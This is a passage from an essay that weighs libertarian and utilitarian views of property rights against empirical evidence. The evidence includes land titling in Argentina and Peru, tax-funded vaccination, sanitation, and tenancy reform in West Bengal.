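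A title can also go out of date. In late 2010 Galiani and Schargrodsky surveyed 368 parcels whose occupants had been offered titles between 1989 and 1998. On 106 of them, or 28.8%, the legal owner was no longer the real one. Families had rarely registered changes of ownership. When an owner died, for example, relatives completed the legal procedure in only 10 of 72 cases, apparently because they couldn't afford it.

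One woman, Griselda, lived on land that still legally belonged to her dead mother-in-law. Her husband hit her and had moved into a room at the back, but the couple couldn't afford a divorce and couldn't legally divide or sell the land. Her case fits Mill's view that a right includes a claim to protection. That protection requires a registry and courts, which somebody has to pay for. Rothbard would leave this to private firms and charity, which might or might not have helped her.

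### Land rights elsewhere

Peru ran a much larger programme, which gave titles to more than 1.2 million urban households between 1996 and 2003. Because it reached neighbourhoods at different times, the economist Erica Field could compare families who already had titles with similar families who were still waiting. She found that titles raised the rate of home renovation by more than two thirds, and that families financed most of the increase without loans. In a second paper she found that adults in titled households worked more hours and did more of their work outside the home, while children worked less. Her explanation was that people without titles had been staying at home to guard their property.

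Field's results about housing fit those from Quilmes, but her results about work don't. The law in Quilmes may partly explain this, because families who no longer expected eviction had less need to guard their homes. The government in Peru also chose where to start, so Field's comparison depends more on statistical adjustments than the one in Quilmes.

In *Land Property Rights and Resource Allocation*, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2011) reviewed research on the causal effects of land rights. They report that secure rights increase investment in towns and the countryside, though apparently not by making it easier to borrow. Secure rights also raise productivity and farm earnings in the countryside, but the evidence on earnings in towns is mixed. A later review of rural programmes by Steven Lawry and colleagues found large gains in productivity in Latin America and Asia but small ones or none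 in Africa. They suggested that customary rules already gave many African farmers fairly secure rights to their land, so a government document added little.

This supports part of the indirect utilitarian's case for rights, since people seem to build and plan more when they expect to keep what they have. But customary rules can also give them that expectation, and so can a law that takes land from somebody else.

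### Measures that Rothbard's test forbids

Violating property rights can make people better off, if taxation counts as a violation. A study for the World Health Organization, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, estimated that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths over fifty years. Governments paid for much of that vaccination with taxes.

But that figure compares vaccination with no vaccination, not with vaccination that people pay for voluntarily. Without taxes, parents and charities would have bought many of the vaccines anyway. They would probably not have bought enough, because vaccines, like defence, also protect people who don't pay. Suppose a dose costs $50 and is worth $30 to the person who gets it and $40 to her neighbours. She won't buy it, even though the total benefit is $70. So taxes probably saved far fewer than 154 million lives, but still a great many.

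The evidence on sanitation is more disputed. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin studied the Boston area between 1880 and 1920, when Massachusetts built a system of clean water and sewers. Towns joined at different times, so Alsan and Goldin could compare deaths before and after each town joined. They attributed about a third of the fall in child mortality to clean water and sewers together. But Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees, who studied 25 American cities from 1900 to 1940, found that none of the public health measures they examined, including water filtration, contributed much to the fall in deaths. Their study covered a later period and different cities, so both results could be right, in which case a careful utilitarian would support building sewers in some places and not others.

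Tenancy reform bears more directly on the dispute over property. From 1977 the government of West Bengal in India registered sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop. A registered tenant could stay permanently as long as he gave the landlord a quarter of the harvest. Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak compared districts that registered more tenants with those that registered fewer, and compared West Bengal with neighbouring Bangladesh, which had no such reform. They attributed about 28% of the later growth in the state's farm productivity to the programme.

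Rothbard would forbid this reform wherever the landlord's title was good, though he wanted tenants to own the land outright where it was stolen. Tenants may have worked harder because they kept more of the harvest and couldn't easily lose their fields. Huerta de Soto describes the same incentive, but here the government created it by limiting what the owners could do. The landlords may have lost income, and productivity figures don't measure their loss of control or whether landlords elsewhere became more reluctant to let land.

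Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found a similar pattern when they compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992. Reforms that changed the terms of tenancy were associated with falling rural poverty, but laws meant to redistribute land were not, perhaps because landowners found ways around them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Quilmes, because states that passed reforms may also have differed in other respects. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all policies that violate Rothbard's rules have the same effects.

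A defender of the claim that justice is always efficient could reply that free people would have done even better without the taxes and the tenancy laws. No study can rule this out, but the claim is then no longer a finding, because it depends on a society that nobody has observed.

### From secure rights to absolute ones

Even the best of these studies compare different sets of rules within states that tax, conscript or regulate. They can show that people gain when officials stop seizing property at will, but not what would happen if officials could never take anything.

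Suppose researchers scored countries from 0 to 100 on how well they protect property, with 100 for a society that fully meets Rothbard's test. Suppose average life satisfaction rose steadily from 4 in countries that score 20 to 7 in countries that score 80. At a score of 100, satisfaction might reach 8, or it might fall to 5 if nobody paid enough for courts and disease control. The data from existing countries would be consistent with either result, so extending the trend from 80 to 100 would be a guess.

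Historical examples don't fill the gap. Libertarians often point to medieval Iceland, which had courts and laws but no king, and where victims or their allies had to enforce the judgments. But Iceland also had slaves in its early centuries and a compulsory tithe from the end of the eleventh century. Other stateless societies have also forced people to contribute or obey. If any society has ever met Rothbard's test, nobody seems to have measured how well its members lived.
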